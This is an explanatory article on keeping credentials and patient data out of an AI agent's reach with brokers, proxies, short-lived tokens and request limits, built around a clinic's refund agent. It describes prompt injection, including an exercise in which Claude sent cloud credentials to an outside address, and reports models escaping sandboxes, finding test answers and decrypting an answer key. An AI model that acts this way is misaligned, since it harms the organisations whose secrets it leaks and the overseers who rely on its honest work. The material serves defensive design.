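# Letting AI agents use credentials and private data without seeing them

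## How an agent can act on a secret it does not hold

An AI agent often needs a secret to do its work, such as a password to log in to a website, an access key to move money, or a table of medical records to answer a question about them. The usual arrangement, as Jin, Guo and Cheung describe in *CapSeal* (2026), is to put the secret in a file or program setting that the agent can read. Several security methods, most of them older than AI agents, instead let the agent log in, make a payment or obtain a statistic while the secret stays somewhere the agent cannot read.

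Suppose a clinic runs an agent with two jobs. The agent issues refunds, so it needs the key to the clinic's account with a payment company. It also answers managers' statistical questions about patients, such as how many diabetics missed an appointment last month, so it needs some information from the medical records. Both jobs are realistic. The payment company Stripe lets customers tag a key as belonging to an autonomous agent, and its developer guide, *API keys*, gives refunds as an example of such an agent's work. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company, one of which had 12 access keys in its start-up file. Official advice is more cautious. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive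 tasks, and the clinic's use meets neither condition.

### Agents, contexts and bearer tokens

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, together with the software that runs it in a loop. A tool is an ordinary program, such as a web browser or a database search. The model reads the task and writes a request to use a tool. The software runs the tool and returns the result as text, which the model reads before choosing the next step. This repeats until the model determines that the task is done. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs (large language models) autonomously using tools in a loop".

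The context is all the text the model can read at a given moment: its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the results its tools have returned. The sandbox is the isolated computing environment where the agent's code runs, with its own files and, usually, restricted network access. A secret can be in the sandbox without being in the context, for instance in a settings file that the model has not opened. This protects the secret only weakly, because one command to print the file brings the secret into the context, and a program that the agent writes can send the file elsewhere without the model ever reading it. Keeping a secret from an agent therefore requires keeping it out of both the sandbox and the context.

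A credential is data that proves a right of access, and most of the credentials that agents use are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use without further proof of identity. The clinic's payment key is a bearer token. According to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, any person, agent or system with an account's secret key can create charges, issue refunds, read customer data and trigger payouts, so the company recommends giving agents a key with narrower permissions. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source connectors between agents and outside services, which found that 88% need credentials and 53% rely on fixed keys or personal access tokens.

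### Where a secret goes once an agent has read it

A person who reads a password can keep it in mind and write it nowhere. Agent software writes down nearly everything, because the model depends on text for its knowledge of what it has already done. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, trace how one pasted key spreads into several stores:

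- Conversation history, which the software feeds back to the model as the work goes on. When the history grows too long, many agents summarise it and continue from the summary, and the summary may carry the key along.
- Logs of what the agent ran and which requests it sent. Jones and Hardt were already warning in 2012 that a token placed in a web address would very probably end up in a log.
- Memory, meaning notes that the agent saves for later sessions. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, point out that data from one session can resurface in another, in front of a different user.
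- Generated code, where the agent may paste the key into a script that colleagues later share or publish.
- Error messages, which can repeat the failed request with the key still in it.

These stores retain text for later retrieval, so deleting the key from one leaves the copies in the others. The list of places is longer for patient records, because database results and messages between agents may also contain the data.

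### Possession, use and inference

An agent possesses a secret when it can reproduce the secret or something that works equally well. Jin and colleagues include the second condition in their definition, so an agent that never sees a password but obtains a reusable login session effectively has the password.

The clinic's agent can refund the wrong patient, or refund the right one forty times, without ever seeing the payment key. Preventing this wrongful use requires separate limits on amounts, recipients and frequency. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after a company moves its credentials into a vault that attaches them to the agent's requests. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The score for a connection with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because a valid token that allows deletion still allows it wherever the token is stored.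 Employees of the vault's maker assigned the scores by judgement, so the exact numbers are weak evidence, but the vault's design explains why the second score fell less.

Inference means working the secret out from results. Suppose the agent asks how many patients take a certain antidepressant and receives the answer 212. It then asks for the same count without the residents of 14 Mill Road and receives 211. If only one patient lives at that address, the agent can combine the two answers to learn that she takes the drug, without seeing her record. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes input privacy, which keeps those who process data from seeing it, from output privacy, which keeps those who receive the result from reasoning back to the data. A system with perfect input privacy can still answer both questions and so reveal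 what the patient takes.

### Why the kind of secret matters

Security engineers use the term "oracle" for any service that acts on a secret for an agent or answers questions about that secret. How much an oracle reveals depends on the secret it protects.

A key made of 128 random bits has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so guessing it at a billion tries a second would take about 5 × 10²¹ years on average. The agent can use such a key through an oracle a million times and be no closer to knowing it, as long as the replies never contain the key or confirm part of it. The danger is that someone copies the key, but the clinic can then replace it.

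An agent can guess passwords and PINs that people choose, even when it cannot see them. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so an agent with unlimited attempts will find it in about 5,000 tries on average. Limiting attempts therefore matters as much as keeping the PIN secret.

Personal records can leak gradually, because every accurate statistic computed from the clinic's patient records can reveal a little about the patients. Unlike a password, a diagnosis cannot be replaced once it has leaked.

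The hardest secrets to protect are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a named person is a patient or whether the clinic is about to close, because a single answer that depends on such a fact can reveal all of it. Lahjouji and Colaco describe attacks that use only ordinary queries to determine whether a given document is in a private collection. If the task requires the fact, as when the agent must write the letters telling staff about the closure, no method can keep the agent from knowing it.

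### Careless, injected and self-directed agents

Secrets leak through agents for different reasons, and a defence against one cause may not work against another. The mildest cause is carelessness, as when an agent debugging software prints a settings file, finds the error, and pastes the whole file, including a key, into a public bug report. No one was trying to steal the key, and hiding it from the agent prevents the leak.

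In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads, to make the agent serve their own purpose. The Record gives the example of a job application with invisible text instructing the screening system to approve the candidate. A patient's email to the clinic could likewise include an instruction to send the agent's payment key to some address. Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the weakness comes from the technology itself, which does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. ITPro reported in *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* that the agency thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix the weakness.

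Training has made the attack harder but not impossible. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts on one benchmark, and in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt and try 100 times. The result was much worse when the instructions came through a trusted person. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that, among routine steps, told it to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

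A self-directed model seeks a secret without an outsider's instructions, either for its own reasons or to finish its task. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a job, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and work out which benchmark they were taking in order to decrypt its answer key. At the clinic, an agent whose refund fails for lack of permission might look for a key with more permissions. The cyber agencies add that some AI systems have shown they can deceive strategically, including by hiding their abilities and intentions.

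Blocking unknown network destinations works reasonably well against injection, because an outsider gains the key only if the agent can send it out. It is a weaker defence in this case, because a self-directed model may simply use the key with the payment company, which the clinic has to allow. Keeping the key out of the sandbox covers both situations. Anthropic recommends this because a key that never enters the sandbox cannot be taken out of it, regardless of who or what makes the attempt.

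### Four methods and their adversaries

A credential broker is a trusted program outside the sandbox that holds credentials and adds them to the agent's approved requests. It protects the clinic's key from the agent and anyone steering it. A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area whose memory should be unreadable even to whoever controls the machine, including its owner and operating system. A data clean room answers approved queries about private data without handing over the records, which protects patients from the party asking the questions. Encrypted computation processes data while it stays encrypted or split into shares, so the computers doing the work and the companies that own them learn nothing from it.

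Only the broker and the clean room directly restrict what the agent can do. Lahjouji and Colaco note that enclaves and cryptography protect against untrusted infrastructure but do not restrict the agent's behaviour. If the clinic keeps its records in an enclave on a rented server, the hosting company cannot read them, but an agent that can ask the enclave any question can still extract the records one answer at a time. If the agent itself controls the machine, for example as its administrator, the enclave shuts out the agent too. Jin and colleagues propose combining the methods by running the broker inside an enclave, so that an intruder on the broker's machine cannot read the keys from its memory.

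### Why possession matters

If the agent issues refunds through a broker, the clinic can stop it at any time by switching the broker off. Until then, the clinic can use the broker to count, cap or refuse every refund. These controls don't apply to an agent that has its own copy of the key. Ganesan stresses that bearer secrets work from any machine, so refunds could continue from a computer unknown to the clinic even after it has shut the agent down. Trask and colleagues call this the copy problem: whoever shares information gives the recipient control over its use. They hold that tools and laws can reduce the harm but that nothing truly solves the problem.

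Stripe's customers can partly remedy the theft of a key by rotating it, which revokes the old key and issues a replacement. Someone first has to notice that a copy exists, and the clinic then has to update every other program that relied on the old key. To ease that work, Stripe lets both keys function for up to seven days, but a thief can also keep using the old key during that time. Copied patient records can't be revoked or replaced in this way.

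Some designs give the agent only a credential of little value. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, the user's credentials stay in the computer's own password store, and the isolated machine where the agent's code runs receives a token with reduced permissions for that session only. A hijacked agent could still leak this bearer token, but revoking it does not affect the user's own credentials.

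## Putting a credential broker between the agent and the service

Most credential brokers are proxies, programs that receive network requests and pass them on. Docker's software for running agents in sandboxes on a developer's computer has one built in. Infisical, which makes software for storing company secrets, offers another. Both companies document their designs in enough detail to trace a refund through them.

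### One refund, from placeholder to receipt

To refund a patient $40, the clinic's agent runs a short script. The script reads the payment key from a setting in the sandbox, as scripts normally do, but the setting holds only a placeholder. In Docker's *Manage credentials*, the placeholder is a generated string beginning with "sbx-cs-", and users can choose another format for tools that check a key's format before they start. The script puts the placeholder in the request's Authorization header, one of the labelled lines that come before the content, or body, of a web request. It addresses the request to api.stripe.com, but other settings in the sandbox send it to the broker.

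One broker may serve many agents, so it has to identify the caller. Infisical's *Security & Architecture* describes a scheme in which each request carries the agent's short-lived identity token. The broker rejects any request without a valid token, then looks up which services the agent may use. The agent can read its token and could leak it, but the token does not give access to the secret store. Anyone who holds the token can only send requests through the broker, to services the agent is allowed to use.

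The broker then compares the destination with a list of approved hosts. Without this check, a prompt-injected agent could send a placeholder to an attacker's server, and the broker would insert the real key. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents on its own servers, lets the customer choose whether a secret is "limited" or "unrestricted". A limited secret goes only to named hosts, with at most 16 entries in the list. According to Anthropic, an unrestricted secret is restricted only by the sandbox's general network policy. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* strongly recommends the limited setting.

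After approving the destination, the broker answers the script in Stripe's place, decrypts the request and swaps the placeholder for the real key. Docker's proxy makes this swap only in headers that the user has configured, never in the body. Otherwise, if the agent wrote the placeholder into a comment field on the refund, the broker would put the real key there, and Stripe would store it where anyone with access to the clinic's payment records could read it. Anthropic's version has a setting that also allows replacement in the body, which some services need.

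The broker makes its own encrypted connection to Stripe, checks Stripe's certificate as usual, and forwards the request. To Stripe, this is a normal call from a customer with a valid key.

The service's reply can expose the key, for instance in an error message that repeats the request's headers. Docker's proxy therefore searches the reply for the key, both in its original form and in three common encodings, and masks any matches. The proxy returns an error for partial replies, because they could contain pieces of the key that the search would not match. It can still miss a key that the service has split across separate fields, and it does not inspect messages sent over WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions. It also masks only secrets that users have defined themselves, which excludes the keys for Docker's built-in services, such as GitHub and OpenAI. Docker acknowledges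 that the filter cannot guarantee secrecy. Normally there is nothing to mask, and the agent receives the refund's number and amount.

### Reading the traffic and closing the other routes

TLS, the standard encryption between a program and a website, protects web requests to Stripe. A relay between the agent and Stripe can see the host name and the amount of data, but it cannot find a placeholder inside the encrypted text, and Stripe would reject a message whose encrypted bytes had been changed. The broker can therefore insert the key only if the agent's encrypted connection ends at the broker, which then opens a new one to Stripe.

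For this to work, programs in the sandbox must accept the broker's certificate as if it were Stripe's. Infisical creates a certificate authority for each customer organisation and keeps its private key on the Infisical server. The broker receives an intermediate certificate, valid for seven days, and uses it to make a certificate for each host an agent contacts. The program that launches the agent copies the authority's public certificate to the agent's machine and points six settings at it, because different tools look for trusted certificates in different places.

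The broker can read everything the agent sends through it, including the names of patients who receive refunds. Pluto Security examined Managed Agents from inside the sandbox in April 2026 and found that Anthropic's proxy decrypts all outgoing traffic, which lets Anthropic see all of it. Whoever runs the broker belongs on the clinic's list of parties with access to patient data.

Infisical's launcher routes traffic to the broker through settings in the agent's environment, but a program in the sandbox can erase or ignore those settings. The payment key is safe even then, because a refund request sent straight to Stripe carries only a placeholder and fails. A direct connection would still let the agent use a different key it found in a configuration file, or send patient records to an outsider, with no record at the broker.

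Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, draws on companies' experience with similar gateways for employees' use of cloud services to argue that rules enforced by the network are stronger than rules that depend on the user's software to cooperate. He recommends using firewall rules to block direct connections to the services behind the broker, and comparing the services' logs with the broker's, since a call that appears only in the service's log must have gone around the broker. His document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone may post to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that has no standing as a standard. This version was due to expire on 30 September 2026.

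Pluto Security tried to get around the proxy in Managed Agents. When the researchers erased the proxy settings, the sandbox could no longer resolve domain names, and direct connections to IP addresses timed out. The proxy login did not work when copied to a different sandbox. The researchers had allowed one host, but the proxy's list contained six more, which Anthropic had added for purposes such as error reporting. Customers who do not set a list of allowed hosts get unrestricted internet access. Infisical's broker also forwards requests to unlisted hosts unless the operator sets it to block them.

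The broker must run outside the sandbox. Code in the Managed Agents sandbox runs with full administrator rights, which generally let a program read the files and memory of other programs in the same sandbox. Infisical recommends running the broker on a separate machine on a private network, reachable only from the machines that run agents. Docker's proxy runs on the developer's computer, outside the sandbox, and takes keys from the system's password store. On Linux machines without such a store, it falls back to a file that any process with the right permissions can read.

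Shared folders can undo this separation. Docker lets a user fetch a key by running a helper script on the host computer. If the script is in a folder the sandbox can write to, the agent could replace it, and the host would run the agent's version with access to the key. Docker tells users to keep these scripts, and everything they load, out of such folders.

### Placeholders or named connectors

A proxy that replaces placeholders with real credentials works with almost any tool that uses the web. Infisical says its Agent Vault spread quickly for this reason, because commands, software libraries and hand-written requests all end up as web requests, which the broker can treat alike. Anthropic added the design to Managed Agents after launch, and its *New in Claude Managed Agents* notes that the design works for most command-line tools that send their key in a web request. Google's managed agents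 can work this way too. In *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (2026), the agent sets its GitHub token to "dummy", which satisfies the GitHub tool's own check, and the proxy puts in the real token.

Under this design the agent can still read the placeholder, the broker's public certificate, its own login to the broker and every reply. Pluto Security decoded the login in Managed Agents and found the customer and session identifiers, whether US health-privacy rules apply, and the full list of permitted hosts. An attacker who hijacked the agent would learn from that list where the agent can send data.

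The alternative that Anthropic built first is a named connector. The agent asks for a tool, such as one that issues a refund, and a program outside the sandbox makes the call. The agent never composes the web request that carries the key, so nobody has to intercept encrypted traffic. However, someone must write and maintain a connector for every service. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools.

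Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains how the company came to use a broker. Its first version kept the session's log, the loop that calls the model, and the agent's code in one container with the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. An attacker could then use the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens' permissions but noted that this relies on an assumption about what Claude cannot do with a limited token, and that the assumption becomes less safe as models improve. Instead, it moved the loop and the log out of the sandbox where the agent's code runs and put the tokens for connectors in a vault. When Claude calls a tool, a proxy takes a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and contacts the service. Neither the sandbox nor the loop receives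 the credential. The median delay before the first output also fell by roughly 60%, because sessions no longer wait for a sandbox they may not need.

Here the agent can read only the tool's description and its results. But even a connector that fully hides a credential can use the wrong person's. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, a review by the blogger hi120ki, points out that anyone with a workspace's API key can use any vault in that workspace. If Bob starts a session with Alice's vault, his agent can read and edit Alice's documents. hi120ki advises companies to keep ordinary users out of the management console and give them a separate page where they can register only their own accounts.

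Posta's *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* describes a broker called agentgateway that ties each credential to a user. The first time an agent needs a user's GitHub account, the call fails and returns a link. The user opens the link in an ordinary browser and grants access, and the broker stores the resulting token under that user's identity for later calls.

### The Git token in Managed Agents

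Anthropic has a third arrangement for code in Git repositories. Git is the program most developers use to track versions of a project, and a repository holds the project's files and history. When a customer attaches a repository to a session, Anthropic copies it into the sandbox before the agent starts. The agent can then fetch changes from GitHub and send its own without logging in.

Anthropic's first account, *Scaling Managed Agents*, does not make clear where the token for this access is kept. It describes tokens as unreachable from the sandbox, but also describes using the repository's token to make the copy and wiring it "into the local git remote". A remote is Git's saved address for the server. Developers sometimes write a token into that address. Git then keeps the token in plain text in the project's settings, and the command `git remote -v` prints it. A token stored this way would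 be readable even if the agent never had to handle it.

More specific descriptions suggest that the token stays outside the container. *Managed Agents*, a developer guide that appears to be Anthropic's but circulates in a third-party copy, states that the token never enters the container and that a Git proxy on Anthropic's side adds it after the request has left. Anthropic documents the same mechanism for the cloud version of Claude Code, its coding agent, where GitHub credentials never enter the session's virtual machine. This makes the guide's account more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because Claude Code is a related product, not the same one. *Accessing GitHub*, Anthropic's official instructions for Managed Agents, explains what the token is for but not where it is kept. Neither outside review settles where the token is kept. hi120ki repeats Anthropic's original wording, and Pluto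 Security, which found environment settings and attached files readable, reports nothing about the Git token.

The token is probably not readable inside the sandbox, but the evidence is Anthropic's own statement and an unconfirmed copy of a guide. A customer can check by creating a test token, printing the remote's address, and searching the sandbox's files and settings for the token.

Other sandboxes do store credentials that the agent can read. E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, offers a command named `dangerouslyAuthenticate` that saves Git credentials on the sandbox's disk. E2B warns that any process or agent in the sandbox can read them.

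### A proxy or a short-lived token

A broker can also give the agent a real credential that soon expires, which is the preferred model in Hartman's draft. The agent sends a signed request naming the service, the action and how long it needs access, such as 60 seconds to post in one Slack channel. One component of the broker approves or rejects the request, using fixed rules and the agent's past behaviour, and passes risky requests to a person. A separate component takes the long-lived credential from the vault, uses it to obtain a temporary token from the service, and hands that token to the agent. Because approval and credential handling are kept separate, an intruder who breaks into one component does not gain control of both.

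The agent's request also includes a written justification. The draft forbids the broker from considering it when deciding on the request, because a hijacked agent could write a persuasive one. The justification serves only as evidence for investigators afterwards.

Hartman compares the proxy and the token with a last resort for old services, in which the agent gets the long-lived key itself and the broker revokes it after the task:

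| | Proxy | Short-lived token | Long-lived key, later revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent holds a working credential | Never | Until the token expires | Until revocation |
| Added delay | An extra network hop on every call | One request to obtain the token | None |
| Works with | Any service | Services that issue such tokens | Any service |
| Single point of failure | Yes | No | No |
| Damage if the agent is compromised | Minimal | Limited by the token's lifetime | Full until revocation |

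The table makes the token model look more resilient to failures than it is. An agent with a valid token can keep working when the broker goes down, but the draft also prohibits issuing new tokens during an outage. With 60-second tokens, work would stop within about a minute.

The main argument for tokens is that they scale better than a proxy. A proxy handles every request and reply, so it must parse each service's format and can become a bottleneck. A token broker only issues the token and doesn't handle the requests that follow. The large cloud companies and GitHub already issue such tokens.

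The objection is that the agent holds a token worth stealing. Hartman's remedy is DPoP, a standard that ties a token to a cryptographic key pair. The agent creates the pair, and the broker links the token to the public key. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the service checks both the signature and the token, so an outsider who copies only the token cannot use it.

Posta argues that the draft has its priorities backwards and that most businesses should use the proxy. DPoP protects a token only if the service checks the signature, and he reports that this check is missing for GitHub's personal tokens, ordinary API keys and most business software. His company sells such a proxy, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but a buyer can look up which services check signatures. DPoP also gives limited protection when the agent itself is the adversary, because the agent has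 both the token and the private key. It can sign any request until the token expires, or send both to someone else. The draft acknowledges that a thief with both defeats the protection.

The proxy is the better choice for the clinic's refunds. Refunds are infrequent, so the extra hop adds little overhead, and the clinic can count or stop each one at the proxy. Tokens make more sense when an agent has to move large files in and out of cloud storage, where a leaked token would work for only a few minutes and open only one folder.

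### CapSeal

CapSeal, the broker that Jin and colleagues built, is a narrower kind of proxy. The agent asks for permission to perform one kind of action and receives a handle, a reference number that has no value outside its session. A refund would pass through six stages:

1. Registration: the broker opens a session and gets the caller's identity from the operating system, so that one program cannot pose as another.
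2. Capability request: the agent states what it intends to do and within what bounds, for example sending requests to Stripe's refund address.
3. Policy evaluation: the broker grants the request, refuses it or demands further approval.
4. Invocation: the agent sends the handle and the refund's details, with a sequence number, a one-time random value and the time. These let the broker reject a copied message that someone sends again.
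5. Mediated execution: the broker checks the message against the session and the agreed bounds, inserts the key and contacts Stripe.
6. Audit export: the broker produces cryptographic evidence of the transaction for a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

CapSeal checks the request's structure as well as its destination. It can require that a refund request contain only a payment number and an amount, and it refuses a badly formed request before using the key. It also rejects any login header that the agent supplies. The agent can read its handles and the replies, but the broker first removes credentials from the replies. CapSeal would still allow a well-formed refund to the wrong patient.

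Jin and colleagues treat SSH separately. SSH is the usual way to log in to a remote computer and run commands there. It uses a private key to sign a challenge from the remote machine. Many developers keep the key in a small helper program, called an SSH agent (unrelated to AI agents), and let other programs request signatures from it. Docker makes this helper available to many of its sandboxes by default. Code in the sandbox cannot copy the private key, but it can use the helper's signatures to log in to any machine that accepts the key and that the network rules allow.

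Jin and colleagues consider this too loose, because limits on what the helper may sign are hard to enforce. CapSeal's broker runs the remote command itself and restricts the machine, user name, command form, number of arguments and output length. It also compares the remote machine's identity with a value recorded in advance, to prevent an attacker from substituting another machine. In their example, that value is only "ssh-ed25519", the name of a key type that many servers use. Unless the value is abbreviated, the comparison in that example would protect very little.

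CapSeal adds little delay. Over 500 web requests, the median time rose from 0.160 milliseconds without a broker to 0.309 with one. For SSH commands, it rose from 7.470 to 7.678. Jin and colleagues also timed their own simplified reconstructions of two rival defences, which added 0.232 and 0.736 milliseconds to web requests. All the targets were local, no language model took part, and the SSH figures leave out the time to connect and log in. The results therefore measure the broker's own checks. A broker on a separate machine would also add network travel time to each call. Both delays are small compared with the seconds a model often needs to choose its next step.

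The security results are less informative. In scripted attempts to extract a web key, both comparison systems leaked it every time and CapSeal never did, which is expected because only CapSeal withholds the key. The comparison systems didn't leak the SSH key either, so that test doesn't show that CapSeal's stricter treatment helped.

### Logins that do not fit in a header

Swapping a placeholder for a key works when the key travels unchanged in a request. Many logins do not work that way.

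When a person logs in to a website, the browser sends the password in the body of a request, sometimes after a script on the page has altered it. A broker that can edit bodies could insert the password in simple cases. The website then returns a session cookie, which is a bearer token, so the broker must also keep the cookie from the agent and add it to later requests. Otherwise, the browser has to run outside the sandbox, after a person or a trusted program has logged in, with the agent restricted to actions such as clicking and typing. The agent must not have access to the browser's developer tools, since they display cookies. Managed Agents can now use hosted browsers from Browserbase and KERNEL. The vault hides the key to the browser service, but this does not by itself protect the passwords for the websites the agent visits.

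Placeholders don't work for services that require signed requests. Amazon's cloud service, for example, never receives the secret key. The customer's software uses the key *k* and the request *m* to compute a signature, in essence HMAC(*k*, *m*), where HMAC is a standard function whose output is practically impossible to forge without the key. If the agent's software has only a placeholder *p*, it computes the wrong signature, HMAC(*p*, *m*), and the request contains no copy of *p* for the broker to replace. The broker has to compute a new signature with the real key, which requires implementing each service's signing rules. The alternative in Hartman's draft is to give the agent temporary Amazon keys, which the agent can read.

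Databases often use their own protocols, which a web proxy cannot handle, and many check the password through a challenge and response similar to a signature. Infisical's *Agent Proxy* points to credentials that the platform generates for one use and that soon expire. These limit the harm from a leak, but the agent can read them if its software makes the connection. A broker can avoid this by logging in to the database itself and relaying the agent's queries. Infisical sells brokered sessions of this kind for a company's own systems. The clinic could also give the agent a connector that runs only a few fixed queries, which would hide the password and keep the agent from exploring the whole database.

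### What has to be trusted

With any of these designs, the clinic has to trust the isolation between the sandbox and the broker. CapSeal runs on the same machine as the agent and relies on the operating system to keep the two apart. Jin and colleagues exclude attackers with administrator rights from their guarantees. An agent with those rights could read the keys from the broker's memory. The clinic also has to trust the broker's administrators, who could change its rules, and the service, which could send the key back in a form that no filter recognises.

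Above all, this design depends on the broker's software being secure. Hartman rates a break-in at the broker as the most severe threat in his design, because the broker has access to every agent's credentials. He cites the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a program that passes companies' requests to AI providers and holds the keys for them. Attackers added code to the published software that collected passwords and keys from every machine that ran the altered versions. By the estimates he cites, attackers in the wider campaign took more than 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials and affected about 500,000 corporate identities. Posta acknowledges the same risk in his own product, whose database holds the GitHub and Slack tokens of every user who has granted access.

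A broker can reduce this exposure by holding each credential only briefly. Hartman's draft requires the broker to erase a credential from memory as soon as it has issued the temporary token. For speed, Infisical's broker instead keeps the keys of all active agents in memory, refreshes them every 60 seconds, and discards an agent's keys after that agent has been idle for about ten minutes. An intruder on the broker's machine could copy all of these keys at once. The intruder could also copy the private key of the broker's seven-day certificate and use it to pose as any website to the clinic's agents until the certificate expired.

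## Limiting what the agent can do with a credential it cannot see

A broker can keep the clinic's payment key secret and still let the agent use it to empty the account. If the broker checks only that a request is going to Stripe, the agent can do everything the key allows.

### The confused deputy

A program in the broker's position can become a confused deputy, meaning that someone who lacks its authority gets the program to use that authority for them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file to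 receive the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler wrote statistics with Tymshare's permission and debugging output on the customer's behalf, but it had no way to tell the operating system which authority it was using. Checking file names would have been a poor fix, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reason to write there. Tymshare kept adding conditions to the rule for opening a file until it contained 14 "and"s and "or"s.

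The clinic gives the broker authority over the Stripe account, but the agent chooses the payment and the amount. Hidden instructions in a patient's email can determine both. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, call the agent itself a confused deputy, since injected text can turn its legitimate authority to an attacker's purpose. The clinic therefore has two deputies in sequence, the agent and then the broker, and only the broker follows fixed rules.

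Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and authorises its holder to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a customer with no capability for the billing file could not send output there. The clinic's booking system could issue a reference meaning "refund payment 4417, up to $40", which the agent could pass to the broker but not alter. CapSeal's handles are similar, except that the agent requests the handle and proposes its limits, so the handles protect only as well as the policy that grants or refuses those requests.

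### How much risk a hidden key leaves

The threat scores that Kenney and colleagues gave for Corvic AI's vault suggest that isolating the key leaves much of the danger in place. Each score multiplies a threat's likelihood by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5. The score for sending a credential to the wrong website fell from 20 to 4, and the score for reusing a stolen long-lived token fell from 20 to 8. Indirect prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, because it targets the agent's choice of action, which the vault does not control. Apart from one minor threat, a connection with too many permissions improved by the fewest points, from 20 to 15.

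Lowering one of the two ratings by a single point takes the score from 20 to 15. These expert judgments only rank threats, so the fall does not mean that a quarter of the danger is gone. Corvic would gain from reporting a larger fall, which makes this score more believable than its more favorable scores. All 16 checks in its experiments concerned whether the vault kept credentials hidden and attached them only to the right service, and none measured what a hijacked agent could do with a permitted connection.

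Jin and colleagues tested CapSeal by trying to make agents use credentials on forbidden hosts or for forbidden commands. No attempt succeeded under CapSeal or either of the two comparison systems, so the test could not show any benefit from CapSeal's limits.

### The largest possible loss from the refund key

Suppose the clinic could still refund 2,000 past payments, worth $300,000 in total, and a hijacked agent works unnoticed for five days. These figures are invented. Each row of the table adds one limit to those above it.

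| Limit added | What the agent can still do | Largest loss in five days |
|---|---|---|
| None, with a full secret key | Create charges and payouts, issue refunds, read customer data | No fixed ceiling; $300,000 from refunds alone |
| Method: POST only | The same, except for most reading | No fixed ceiling |
| Path: refunds only | Refund any past payment | $300,000 |
| Amount: $200 per request | Refund any past payment, in parts if necessary | $300,000 |
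| Recipient: payments on a daily list | Refund every listed payment | $22,500 |
| Rate: 10 requests a day | Make 50 refunds of up to $200 | $10,000 |

With a full secret key, the agent could charge patients' saved cards and send the money elsewhere, and the clinic would have to repay it. This is why the first row has no upper limit.

Every web request has a method, usually GET to read something and POST to create or change it. Stripe uses POST for charges, refunds and payouts, so a rule that allows only POST requests does little to protect the money, but it does stop the agent from reading most customer data. Stripe's own permissions can't do this, because permission to write to a resource includes permission to read it.

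The path is the part of the web address after the host name. Restricting it to refunds stops the agent from creating charges or payouts. The agent can still issue refunds, but Stripe does not refund more than the patient paid.

The $200 cap per request slows the loss and makes it easier to notice, but it does not reduce the largest possible loss. The agent can refund a $2,400 payment in 12 parts and repeat this for every patient. Capping the total loss also requires a limit on the number of refunds.

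A card refund normally goes back to the card that paid, so the clinic limits recipients by limiting which payments the agent may refund. Suppose the agent may refund only payments for cancelled appointments, and the booking system lists 30 of these a day, worth $4,500 in total. Over five days the agent could refund at most $22,500. The agent must not be able to change this list. If it also has permission to cancel appointments, it can add any payment to the list.

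With 10 requests a day, the limits combine as

largest loss = min(*V*, *a* × *n* × *d*),

where *V* is the value of all the payments the agent may refund, *a* is the cap per request, *n* is the number of requests a day and *d* is the number of days before someone notices. Here *a* × *n* × *d* is $200 × 10 × 5 = $10,000. The result would be the same without the daily list, which in this case affects only who can receive the money. Noticing the problem on the first day would cut the largest loss to $2,000.

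The broker has to count requests across the whole account. CapSeal attaches its quota to each handle, so an agent that uses up one quota could ask for another handle unless the policy also limits how many it can have.

### Provider scopes, broker rules and request schemas

The clinic can enforce these limits at Stripe, at the broker or at both. Scopes, the permissions that a provider attaches to a key, still apply if someone steals the key or gets around the broker. But Stripe's scopes are coarse. They offer only None, Read or Write for each resource, so they cannot restrict the amount, recipient or rate. According to Stripe's *API permissions reference*, the permission to change or cancel a refund also lets the holder capture charges, which means collecting card payments that a patient's bank has already authorised.

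A broker's rules can be much finer than a service's scopes, and they work even when a service has no useful scopes, but they govern only the traffic that passes through the broker. Jin and colleagues restrict the method, host, path, message size and number of calls, because an ordinary forwarding proxy would let the agent redirect and reshape its requests.

An unsafe default can undo such rules. Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* describes a free broker from Tuskira that gives each agent a profile listing the tools it may use. Unless the operator ties an agent's gateway key to one profile, the agent can name its own profile in the request, so a hijacked agent could choose the one with the most permissions.

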